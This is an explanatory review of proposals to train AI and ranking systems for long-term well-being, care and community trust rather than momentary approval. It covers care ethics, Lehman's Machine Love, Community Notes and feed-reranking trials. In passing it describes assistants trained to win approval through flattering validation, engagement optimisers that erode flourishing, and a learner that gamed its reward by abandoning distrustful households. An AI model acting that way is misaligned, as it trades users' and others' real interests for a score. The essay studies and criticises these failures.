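A user model can describe Ana's concern for Ben accurately even if engineers still train the assistant to win her approval. Several recent proposals would change the training objective rather than the user model. Some would replace the user's approval of a reply with their well-being over months or years. Others start from care, which care ethicists understand as something that happens between people rather than a score that one of them has.

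### Well-being over a longer period

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training based only on what users prefer in the moment. They divide well-being into four facets: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional state, and identity and agency. For each facet, they compare the immediate benefit of using AI with the possible harm of using it repeatedly. For cognitive capacity, for example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise.

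The length of the period measured can decide which reply is better. Suppose, as before, that validation is worth 2 points to Ana on the day and the advice to apologise is worth 1. Suppose also that after validation she loses a quarter of a point each week because she sees less of Ben. The two replies are level after four weeks, and after a year the advice to apologise is ahead by 12 points. An objective that covers one conversation therefore selects validation and one that covers a year selects the advice to apologise, though neither total includes Ben's own losses.

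Denton and colleagues want training signals that cover whole conversations, days, months and years, but they don't propose a formula or questionnaire. They acknowledge several obstacles. Diaries and studies that follow the same people are hard to run on a large scale. If Ana is lonelier after six months, it is difficult to say which of the assistant's habits contributed, if any. Results also tend to arrive after the developer has finished training the model. Recommender companies have already tried to look further ahead than clicks, but they mostly measured "long-term value" by whether users kept coming back, and someone whose friends have drifted away may come back every evening.

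*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), by a group including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes human flourishing as a broader aim for AI. It argues that preventing harm gives developers a minimum standard but nothing to aim for, and compares AI safety to psychology before it began to study happiness as well as illness. In current research, flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

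To measure it, they would test how well a model reasons about moral questions and also follow its users over time, with no fixed period, combining what people report with what researchers observe. The outcomes include mood, loneliness, autonomy, skill and resilience. They also suggest quicker measures that might predict the long-term result, because such studies are slow. One is a change in the user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness, which self-determination theory treats as basic needs. Another is whether a user finishes a task while also learning to do it without help.

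A quick measure of relatedness, the sense of being connected to others, could be misleading. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that people can feel well understood by an assistant and yet be less satisfied with their social lives. Answers to a question about feeling connected might therefore improve because of the assistant itself. Asking specifically about friends and relatives would be safer.

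### Friendship as one score among several

Both proposals include relationships, but mostly as part of the user's own well-being. Suppose a developer scores Denton and colleagues' four facets from 0 to 10 and takes the average. With heavy use of an assistant, Ana scores 9 each for cognition, mood and agency but 1 for social health, an average of 7. With lighter use, she scores 6 on all four. The objective therefore favours heavy use, even though it has nearly ended her friendships.

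The developer could instead use the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. Heavy use then scores about 5.2 and lighter use still scores 6. This makes the friendship much harder to trade away for gains in the other scores. But the social score is still Ana's, and it could stay high if she replaced Ben with someone more agreeable.

Laukkonen and colleagues review several theories of the good life, including "objective list" theories, which hold that meaningful relationships are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A system built on such a theory could give weight to a friendship that Ana had stopped valuing. But the friendship would still count as a benefit to Ana, so a designer could adopt the theory and still hold that all value belongs to separate people.

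In other passages they seem to reject that claim, writing that the user is not "an atomized unit of preference" and that one person's flourishing is hard to distinguish from that of a family or society. Yet nearly all the outcomes they would track in users are facts about one person. The work of Denton and colleagues has a similar gap. They worry that communities will lose the habit of grieving together after a disaster if each member turns to a private assistant for comfort. Every member might report feeling better, so a survey of individual mood could record this loss as a success.

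### Care ethics

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings with establishing care ethics as a distinct moral theory in the 1980s. Both thought that traditional moral theory had a male bias and overemphasized justice and rights. In *Caring* (1984), Noddings describes an encounter in which the carer attends fully to the person cared for and, for a time, lets that person's aims displace her own. The caring is complete only when the person cared for in some way receives it.

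Virginia Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006) is the clearest challenge to the separate-value claim. Held argues that people in a caring relationship act for both of them together, rather than selfishly or selflessly, and that their aims include the well-being of the relationship itself. On this view, a developer who scored Ana and Ben accurately and added the scores would still have left out the well-being of their relationship.

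Noddings' description raises an objection to calling a machine caring, because a carer must have aims of their own to set aside. When Ben spends an evening helping Ana through bad news, she gets his advice and also evidence that she matters to him, because he could have done something else. An assistant may give equally good advice, but it gives up nothing by listening, and nothing she says can hurt it. How much this matters depends on the need. It doesn't matter for a reminder to take medicine, but it probably matters a great deal to someone who has just been bereaved.

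The political scientist Joan Tronto defines care by what people do, which makes her account easier to apply to organisations and software. She and Berenice Fisher describe care as "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair our 'world'". *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) divides the process into four phases, and her earlier book *Moral Boundaries* (1993) pairs each phase with a moral quality. The last column of the table applies them to an assistant.

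| Phase | Quality | What a developer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | Attentiveness | A way to notice needs that nobody has typed, including those of people outside the conversation |
| Taking on the need | Responsibility | A person or organisation that has to answer for it if the need goes unmet |
| Doing the work | Competence | Tests of whether the help worked, and not only of whether the reply was kind |
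| Receiving the care | Responsiveness | A way for those affected to say that the help failed and to get it changed |

Ana asks for a message to Ben, but she may need to keep a friend or to stop feeling guilty, and each need calls for a different message. An attentive assistant would find out which need she has before drafting one. Preference training does include a version of the last phase, since Ana rates the reply. But she rates it before anyone knows whether the message helped, and Ben, who receives the message, doesn't give a rating.

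Tronto makes much the same complaint about hospitals. Satisfaction surveys on nursing often go only to the patient, although relatives may have noticed just as much. The surveys also treat the patient as an independent, well-informed customer, which many patients are not. She also does not think organisations can work from a fixed list of needs, because professionals and the people they care for may disagree about what is needed, professionals may have agendas of their own, and other people can manipulate the needs that disadvantaged people express.

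Tronto warns that care is always at risk of paternalism, in which carers assume they know people's needs better than those people do, and parochialism, in which carers favour people close to them. An assistant designed to attend only to its user is parochial, even if it treats her kindly. Tronto's remedy is for institutions to state their purposes, let people openly dispute who holds power, and adapt to individual differences. These ideas don't give engineers a number to maximise, but engineers could use the four qualities as minimum requirements and refuse to release a system that fails any of them.

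### Machine Love

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) is an early attempt to put ideas of this kind into software. Lehman adopts the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's view that love is largely a skill of supporting another person's growth. A machine could then act lovingly without having feelings, and Lehman would prefer that it didn't pretend to have any. Fromm's account has four parts: care, or active concern for the person's life and growth; responsibility, or being able and ready to respond; respect, or wanting the person to develop in their own way; and knowledge, which deepens over time.

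Lehman's experiments simulate one person on a grid. The person has the five levels of need in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, from food and shelter up to fulfilling one's potential, and always pursues the lowest unmet need. Each useful square has a salience (how attractive it is) and a replenishment rate (how quickly it satisfies the need). When Lehman added squares that appeared to offer belonging but supplied it slowly, the person spent longer on them and met fewer needs overall.

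Lehman then let an algorithm redesign the grid to maximise engagement. At first, engagement and flourishing rose together. Later the algorithm filled the grid with attractive squares that barely satisfied anyone, and flourishing fell. This outcome follows from how Lehman built the grid, but it shows how a company that checked only the early results could conclude that engagement and flourishing rise together.

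In the next experiment, the system no longer had access to the person's needs and instead used OpenAI's language model davinci-003 to assess a written log. In one log, the person repeatedly worked for 75 minutes, browsed social media for 280 and ate for 75. Lehman prompted the model with the question of whether a thoughtful friend would say that this person was growing and flourishing, and the answer was consistently no. The answer was yes for people who met friends, wrote poetry and went to therapy. When an algorithm redesigned the grid to make a yes more likely, the simulated person met more needs than on either of the original grids.

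This "naive care" system failed when Lehman introduced people who thrived online. They had perhaps found a community of artists, and browsing met their needs for belonging, esteem and creativity. Because their logs looked like those of the compulsive browsers, the system classified them as not flourishing either. It applied a general assumption about people to individuals it had no information about beyond their logs, which is the paternalism Tronto warns against.

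Lehman corrected the system by adding responsibility and respect, so that it could ask users about their experience and their answers could overrule its first guess. One simulated user replied that seeing other people's perfect lives made them feel inadequate, and another said they had found interesting communities to join. After such conversations, the system could consistently tell the two kinds of users apart.

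The test was easier than it looks because language models played the users, their instructions specified whether social media was good for them, and they answered candidly. A real person with a compulsive habit may not recognise or admit it, and Lehman stresses that people often misjudge what would fulfil them. Asking therefore protects people who are in trouble and deny it less than it protects people who are doing well. A more cautious system might ask when the user last saw a friend, and ask again a month later. Fromm's "responsibility" also lacks part of what Tronto means by the word, since nobody has to answer for a wrong judgment.

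The simulated world barely models other people, and a friend is a square that replenishes the user's need for belonging. In the experiment on Fromm's fourth principle, knowledge, a simulated app reads the user's diary of a romance and infers how comfortable each partner is with closeness. When an anxious user is with a partner who keeps withdrawing, the app explains the pattern. The user then moves on sooner to somebody more secure, and the user's flourishing rises earlier. Lehman chose this solution for simplicity and notes that such couples have other ways to improve things. But the score covers only the user, so if the couple tried to repair the relationship instead, any benefit to the partner would not count.

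The app was also least reliable when only one partner was secure, and usually classified both as secure. When it had at least four diary entries and high confidence, it made no mistakes about couples in which both partners were secure, or about anxious people with avoidant partners.

Lehman's own hopes are more social than the simulation, and include social media that helps lonely people find each other instead of offering them AI companions. Later work has used Lehman's idea mostly in arguments. Laukkonen and colleagues, for example, draw on it for their measure of whether people learn while being helped. Lehman called for studies with real users, and the early evidence on AI advice is not encouraging. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whom Denton and colleagues cite, found that people were quick to act on an AI's advice about their lives but were no better off for it.

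### When a carer says no

*Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) compares the main ways of training AI systems with relationships between people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward and the system pursues it, much as a subordinate responds to a manager's incentives. Parents also use rewards, and children exploit loopholes in them as AI systems do. When the economist Joshua Gans rewarded his daughter each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, she began forcing him to drink water. But parents use rewards as short-term tactics within a relationship that has larger aims.

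Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, comes closer to care because the more capable party takes on the goals of the less capable one. Preference training, in Christian's view, produces whatever a focus group would approve of most. Neither is enough, because carers often give help nobody asked for and sometimes have to refuse. For example, a system that infers a compulsive gambler's goals from their behaviour will help them gamble.

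Christian considers four grounds on which a carer might refuse. Suppose Ana wants help at midnight with a cruel message to Ben.

- Someone else's preferences may count against it, and Ben would certainly prefer not to receive it.
- Ana's future self may be grateful for the refusal.
- The message may conflict with a higher goal of hers, such as being a loyal friend.
- Keeping the friendship may be good for her on some objective account of well-being, whatever she wants.

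Of the four grounds, only the one based on Ben's preferences recognises that he matters in his own right. It is also the only one that involves no paternalism. Paternalism means overruling people for their own good, so a developer who rejects it completely can still decline, for Ben's sake, to help Ana hurt him.

Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid paternalism through consent. A user could authorise an assistant to hold them to their long-term goals, or choose one that simply follows instructions. This is a sensible rule for matters that mainly affect the user, such as how late Ana stays up. It works less well for friendships, because Ben has not agreed to Ana's choice of an assistant that ignores him. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to decide what systems aim for, but leave open who should prevail when the two disagree.

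Christian adds that care should leave people better able to look after each other and, where possible, no longer in need of care. Satisfaction scores would rarely reward this. He cites experiments by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which children as young as eighteen months spontaneously helped an adult whose hands were full. If helping is such a basic impulse, a machine that meets all of a family's needs deprives its members of the chance to help each other. An assistant designed with this in mind might suggest that Ana ask Ben to help her move house, even though it could book a van in seconds. Booking the van would be better for someone who has nobody to ask.

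### Civic care

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of the University of Oxford have tried to turn Tronto's ideas into a standard for AI systems. Their "6-Pack of Care" consists of her four qualities plus solidarity and symbiosis. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* describes its goal as "relational health", which includes protecting human well-being and dignity.

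In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang describes what this would involve. Attentiveness means gathering observations from the people closest to a problem before optimising anything. Responsibility requires commitments that outsiders can verify. Competence includes audits, fallback plans and tight limits on what a system may access. Responsiveness includes appeals and community-written tests. Solidarity calls for shared rules among people, organisations and AI systems. Symbiosis means a system has capped resources and an expiry date, and needs fresh democratic approval before taking on anything new.

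Tang's systems would belong to a place or a group, such as a school, a clinic or a neighbourhood association. Tang calls them Kami, after the local spirits of Japanese tradition. A neighbourhood's assistant would treat Ana and Ben as members with equal standing, which removes the one-user claim. But Tang says that the approach "mandates a hyper-local, parochial moral scope", and parochialism is one of the two dangers Tronto identifies. Tang answers that people belong to many overlapping groups and that the systems would agree on common rules. This might prevent any one of them from dominating, but it offers less to someone whom every local group has excluded.

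The main example is Taiwan's response to investment scams that used fake videos of public figures. Tang (2026) recounts how 447 people chosen by lottery discussed the problem in 44 online rooms, while AI transcribed the discussion and sorted the arguments. About 85% endorsed the main recommendations, and advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year.

In between, Taiwan changed the law so that social media advertisers had to prove their identity. A rule like that would probably reduce fake advertisements whoever proposed it, so the 94% figure is weak evidence about the software. The discussions may explain why the rule had such wide support. In this example, AI helped an institution pay attention to people who had lost money, but nobody trained a model to increase relational health, and neither Tang nor the Institute gives a formula that would make this possible.

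### What developers promise and test

Developers' own documents now set goals well beyond user satisfaction. OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule against undermining users' human relationships, and it has also gained what Laukkonen and colleagues describe as directives to love humanity and be warm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other support in their life, and a user's reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

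Both companies therefore treat outside ties as part of a good result. But their rules cover how a model replies, and a model can follow them without anyone learning whether its users see more of their friends. The test of endorsement on reflection also relies only on the user's judgment, so Ana might calmly endorse taking all her troubles to Claude even if Ben misses being asked.

Tests for these aims are at an early stage. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, current evaluations of flourishing mostly score a model's answer to one question at a time. Some cover community as well as personal qualities such as humility. Scoring single answers can catch an assistant that tells a lonely user it is all the company they need, but it would miss an assistant that gives many reasonable answers and gradually replaces everyone else the user talks to.

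Developers could also pass such a test simply by training a model to end every reply with a suggestion to call a friend. Better test cases would vary who is in the user's life. For a woman whose husband monitors her phone, advice to rely on the person closest to her could be dangerous, and a user who has just moved abroad may have no one to call. To find out whether the rules work, developers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of a model for weeks, as researchers have done in trials of companionship. They could then survey the users' friends as well as the users.

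Without such evidence, outsiders can't easily tell a commitment from a slogan. Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’* (July 2026), call this danger "care-washing", where a company presents itself or its products as caring but acts in its own interest rather than its users'. They point out that companies profit when people keep using a product and supply more personal data, whereas caring for them may mean discouraging its use. They name Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that have adopted the language of care.

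The conflict of interest is real, but Green and colleagues don't document a case in which either company's language about care concealed a particular practice. They present the companies' sincerity as an open question. The charge would be easier to judge if companies reported what they had given up for users' sake, such as a feature they withdrew because it made people lonelier, even though it raised daily use.

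Green and colleagues also object to the word "care" itself. They argue that care is a relationship, that AI systems cannot take part in one, and that people who get used to simulated care will come to expect less from each other. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green concludes that technology in care must remain a tool. Tronto, however, urged people to think of AI as an institution and not as a tool at a meeting in Oxford in March 2026, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference*. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different things. A nurse can use software as a tool while the public asks the same questions about the company behind it that Tronto asks about a hospital: what its purpose is, who holds power in it, and whether the people it serves can get anything changed.

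Green and colleagues also worry about people who already do caring work, most of them women and many of them badly paid. A June 2026 policy paper from OpenAI recommends helping displaced workers move into care jobs, but Green and colleagues fear that governments will instead treat AI as a substitute for spending on carers. They offer no figures for this, and growing demand from ageing populations could push wages up. But the risk affects how to judge a caring assistant. If a council cuts an elderly man's home visits because an assistant now talks to him every day, he may be highly satisfied with the assistant even though he has lost his only visitor.

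## Objectives that count trust and the state of a community

An objective can include a group-level quantity, such as how much neighbours trust one another, in several ways. Suppose a town is considering three methods of ranking posts on its online forum. It scores each method from 0 to 100, once for readers' satisfaction and once for trust between residents.

| Ranking | Satisfaction | Trust between residents |
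|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 55 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 70 |

If trust is a reward term, the forum maximises satisfaction + λ × trust. It picks A when λ is below 0.5, B when λ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and C when λ is above 0.75. If trust is a constraint, the forum might require a trust score of at least 50 and pick the most satisfying ranking that meets it. It would then pick B, and C's extra 20 points of trust would not affect the choice.

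Surveys of trust are slow, so the forum might instead rank individual posts by a quality expected to build trust, such as approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Trust can also be part of the system's state, which is the set of facts it tracks because they affect what happens next. If residents who distrust each other stop reading the forum, a system rewarded only for readership can earn more reward by preserving trust, but only as far as readership depends on it.

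### When distrust makes people refuse help

*Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) makes trust part of the state in a reinforcement learning problem. It simulates a humanitarian organisation that distributes goods such as solar panels or cook stoves to 15 households over 25 rounds. The learning program decides the quality of service each household gets, within a fixed budget. Each household's trust in the organisation is a number between 0 and 1, and the household accepts a service with that probability.

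The state consists of the network of ties between households, the benefit each household has received, and each household's trust. After every round, the simulation updates trust in two steps:

influence = 0.8 × benefit + 0.2 × fairness

new trust = 0.5 × influence + 0.5 × old trust

Benefit is the average quality of the services received so far. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, calculated for the household and its direct neighbours. If a household has a trust of 0.6, a benefit of 0.1 and a neighbourhood fairness of 0.5, influence is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 and trust falls to 0.39. The probability that the household accepts the next service therefore falls from 60% to 39%.

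The organisation's reward has no term for trust. It combines the households' average benefit, the share of households whose benefit exceeds a minimum, and the leftover resources, which have a weight of c. Trust affects the reward only because households that refuse a service get no benefit from it.

Balepur and colleagues compared a learner that had the households' initial trust levels and the update rule with one that ignored trust. The two mostly behaved alike. When c was 0.75 or more, both gave out almost nothing and trust fell. They differed most clearly at c = 0.5. In communities with an average initial trust below 0.67, the trust-aware learner earned the organisation a higher reward but did not make the distribution fairer or leave people more trusting. Balepur and colleagues suspect that it stopped spending on households that were likely to refuse. A system that tracks trust only to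 predict acceptance can evidently respond to distrust in this way. In more trusting communities, the trust-aware learner improved fairness and trust but somewhat reduced the organisation's reward.

Another learner started without trust levels and estimated them from each household's acceptances and refusals. It generally produced fairer distributions and more trust than the learner that ignored trust, though the organisation did worse. Balepur and colleagues think its cautious estimates kept it from extreme policies, such as serving only one or two households.

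They also tried a quota as a soft constraint. If fewer than half of the households received more than the minimum, the organisation lost ½ × (1 − share served) from its reward, so it would lose 0.4 for serving 3 of 15. The quota increased fairness and trust when c was 0.25 or 0.5, but reduced both at higher values because the learner handed out a few services unevenly to limit the penalty.

The chosen settings almost guarantee trust will fall. The budget is 1 for 15 households, so their average benefit cannot exceed about 0.07, and even with perfect fairness the average influence is at most about 0.25. Old trust loses half its weight every round, so by the end average trust can't be much above 0.25, whatever the learner does. Most of the simulated communities started above 0.25, some at 0.80. The experiment therefore mainly compares how trust declines. It also averages only five runs for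 each setting.

Unexpectedly, households with many neighbours in the network lost more trust, because they saw more unequal treatment. An isolated household had nobody to compare itself with, so it always judged its treatment perfectly fair. If the organisation added trust to its reward, it could in principle raise its score by keeping households from comparing what they had received.

### A trustworthy algorithm for one user

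Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, treat trustworthiness as a property of the algorithm, not as a feeling that rises and falls. They start from the fact that people adapt their behaviour to what they think a platform will do with it. Ana may laugh at a joke about Ben but decide not to like it, because she doesn't want more of them. An algorithm is "κ-trustworthy" for a user if it meets two conditions:

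1. The user does at least as well in the long run by acting naturally as by acting strategically.
2. Acting naturally gives the user an average payoff of at least κ.

In one of their examples, a YouTube user wants "junk" videos in some moods and "healthy" ones in others. If the platform can only represent people with one taste, the user may do better by keeping two accounts. If acting naturally is worth 0.5 to the user and keeping two accounts is worth 0.7, the algorithm fails the first condition. If YouTube learns to recognise both moods, so that acting naturally is worth 0.7 and no strategy does better, the algorithm is 0.7-trustworthy. A platform that gives the user 0.1 whatever they do meets the first condition but fails the second for any κ above 0.1.

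Meeting the first condition can benefit the platform too. Cen and colleagues prove that a company can badly misjudge how a new algorithm would perform if it relies on data from strategic users, because those users would behave differently under the new algorithm.

Neither model includes trust between people. Balepur and colleagues model trust in an institution and include neighbours only as a standard of comparison. Cen and colleagues model one user and one platform. A feed could meet both of their conditions for Ana while showing her posts that make her think less of Ben.

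### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook made interaction between people part of its objective. Metz, reporting for CNN Business from internal documents, writes that users commented on, liked and reshared posts less often in late 2017. The company responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", which assigned points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account the relationship between the people involved, such as a post's author and a commenter. The stated aim was to encourage people to interact more with friends and family, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

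Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that comments and emotional reactions counted for more than likes. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5 (invented weights), a photo of a family reunion with 40 likes and 4 comments scores 60, while a post insulting one side of a local dispute, with 10 likes and 30 angry comments, scores 160. A quarrel between neighbours and a reconciliation are both social interactions, and counting comments doesn't distinguish between them.

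The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained memos in which Facebook's data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts had made angry voices louder, and found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshares. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) reports that company researchers also found publishers and political parties moving towards outrage because it drew comments and reactions. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

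Facebook defended the change and pointed out that partisan divisions have a long history. The memos record what its staff observed but don't establish how much hostility the new metric added. They are good evidence, though, that an objective can count relationships and still reward conflict. Facebook gave weight to the tie between two people but didn't measure whether an exchange had strengthened it.

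### Approval from both camps

Bridging is meant to avoid this fault by ranking content according to approval from people who usually disagree. A post that pleases one side and angers the other scores poorly, however many comments it gets. The best-known example is Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, in which users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

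Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of the midpoint and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system infers these positions, without data on anyone's politics, by placing raters who judge the same notes alike close together. It publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. X has since added further checks.

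Suppose μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, 90 raters are at +1 on the line, and 10 are at −1. The raters at +1 all find one note helpful and those at −1 all find it unhelpful. A different note gets an average rating of 0.8 from both camps. Leaving aside the penalties used in fitting, the model describes the two notes like this:

| Note | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Average of all ratings | i_n | f_n |
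|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bridging | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The partisan note's rating is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 in the second. A simple average would rank this note higher, but only the bridging note's i_n reaches 0.40. Adding another 900 raters from the first camp would raise the partisan note's average to 0.99 and leave its i_n at 0.2.

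In practice, fitting penalises large values, and it penalises i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint factors. The model therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and i_n rises only when viewpoint is a poor explanation. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note:

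i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

In this formula, k is the number of ratings and r is the note's average helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. If r stays at 0.5, a note with 10 ratings has an i_n of only 0.26 and needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

Bridging depends on which camps can be identified from the ratings. If a feed used this rule for ordinary posts, a joke about Ben that amused both conservatives and progressives would get a high i_n even if Ben objected, because his would be only one low rating among hundreds.

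### What Community Notes achieves

Published notes reduce the spread of the posts they correct. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023, of which 6,757 received a published note. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted combination of posts that had spread similarly but never got one. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, the post gained 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than it would have without the note. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6%, 13.3% and 5.5%, because most of the spread had happened before the note appeared.

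Other estimates conflict with these. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and, in a later analysis, no effect on engagement with misinformation. Slaughter and colleagues' method has the advantage of matching each post's history before the note appeared.

Speed and coverage are the main weaknesses. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta's version has published 6%. Language models now write some of the notes, which increases the number waiting for ratings. Laprevotte reconstructed X's main scorer and examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every test except the threshold for i_n. A third would have passed that too with enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never got them because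 raters had moved on after the first day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings on each of eight measures, such as support and opposition from each camp, are at least as strong as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75% of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. A sample of the population rated the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published. The proposed rule published the notes that both rules selected a median of just 0.9 hours sooner, so it would expand coverage more than it would speed up publication.

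The single line of viewpoints is also too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found two separate axes of disagreement. They interpret one as left against right and the other as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided them least on trust and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may be worse, since their i_n was low whether the model had one axis or two. But a system with one axis can't detect agreement between people who share a party but differ over whether to believe official statistics.

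Small communities have a different problem, a shortage of raters. X publishes 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%, so the gap comes from the shortage of raters and not from the formula. Bridging can also be manipulated. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

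These studies measure what happens to false claims, but not whether opposing groups come to trust each other more. Two groups can agree that a photograph is fake without any increase in trust between them.

### Reranking feeds for a social goal

Researchers have tried to influence relations between groups more directly by changing what people see in their feeds. In 2023, Chenyan Jia and colleagues proposed "societal objective functions", which turn a measure from social science into a score that a feed's ranking can raise or lower. They used a language model to score each post by how many of eight attitudes that threaten democracy it expresses, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between parties, and social distrust. In a laboratory test with a fixed feed, demoting high-scoring posts reduced hostility between parties.

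Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, applied the same score to real feeds. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. During the 2024 election campaign, 1,256 American users of X used a browser extension for ten days, and it reordered their feeds from the fourth day. For some, it pushed down political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, and for others it added more of them. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

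The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised it by 2.1 points and seeing more lowered it by 2.5. People who saw fewer also reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling, but their emotions did not differ detectably in the survey afterwards. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

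Random assignment makes this good evidence that ranking affects hostility, though the effect is modest. The extension cut exposure to these posts by 91%, so a platform could not reduce exposure much further with the same method. The confidence interval for the 2.1-point effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The final survey came only a day after the experiment ended.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a much longer experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) also measured trust between people. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. One alternative promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same and demoted insults and moral outrage. A third added news from reliable sources. The last two replaced political posts,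 one with posts that challenged stereotypes of each party and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

The five alternatives, pooled as the researchers had planned, reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Generalised social trust (trust in people at large) rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

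The increase in trust is the most relevant result, because few ranking experiments measure whether people trust each other. But it is fairly weak evidence. Trust was not among the three of ten primary outcomes that changed significantly, and a study that tests many outcomes will sometimes find a small effect by chance. Measures of empathy between groups and support for partisan violence did not change. The survey measured trust in people in general, so it can't show whether participants trusted their own neighbours or friends more.

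The five alternatives differed in ways that matter for choosing an objective:

| Alternative feed | Change in hostility between parties | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | Not significant | |
| Promote constructive posts, demote outrage | −0.042 standard deviations | Social trust rose |
| Add reliable news | −0.044 standard deviations | Reported experiences got worse by 0.068 standard deviations |
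| Challenge stereotypes | Not significant | Reported experiences got worse by 0.064 standard deviations |
| Posts that both parties would value | Not significant | Less time on X |

The feed with added news had the largest estimated effect on hostility, but a company that judged these feeds by how people rated their experience would have rejected it. The individual and social measures therefore favour different designs here. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news was upsetting, or that it displaced posts people valued. The last alternative feed is the closest in principle to bridging, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what both parties would like instead of ratings from members of each, so its weak result provides little evidence about Community Notes.

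The alternatives had only a small effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. Pooled across the alternatives, people spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in hostility if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because the extension didn't work on phones and partly because authors would start writing more constructive posts to get attention. Facebook's experience is a reason for caution about how authors would respond. Authors adapt to the score rather than its purpose, and they might learn to phrase attacks in compassionate language that a classifier scores highly. An experiment that alters only a few thousand feeds can't test this, because it gives authors no reason to change what they write.

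### Who sets the social goal

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, offer a general framework for objectives that serve a whole population. They define the welfare produced by a policy π, which allocates some limited resource, as a weighted average:

welfare(π) = average over people of w(x) × u(x, π)

Here u(x, π) is how much person x benefits under policy π, and w(x) is the weight given to that person. A "social planner" chooses the weights. The planner may be a company's management, a government, or an imaginary figure who represents society's preferences.

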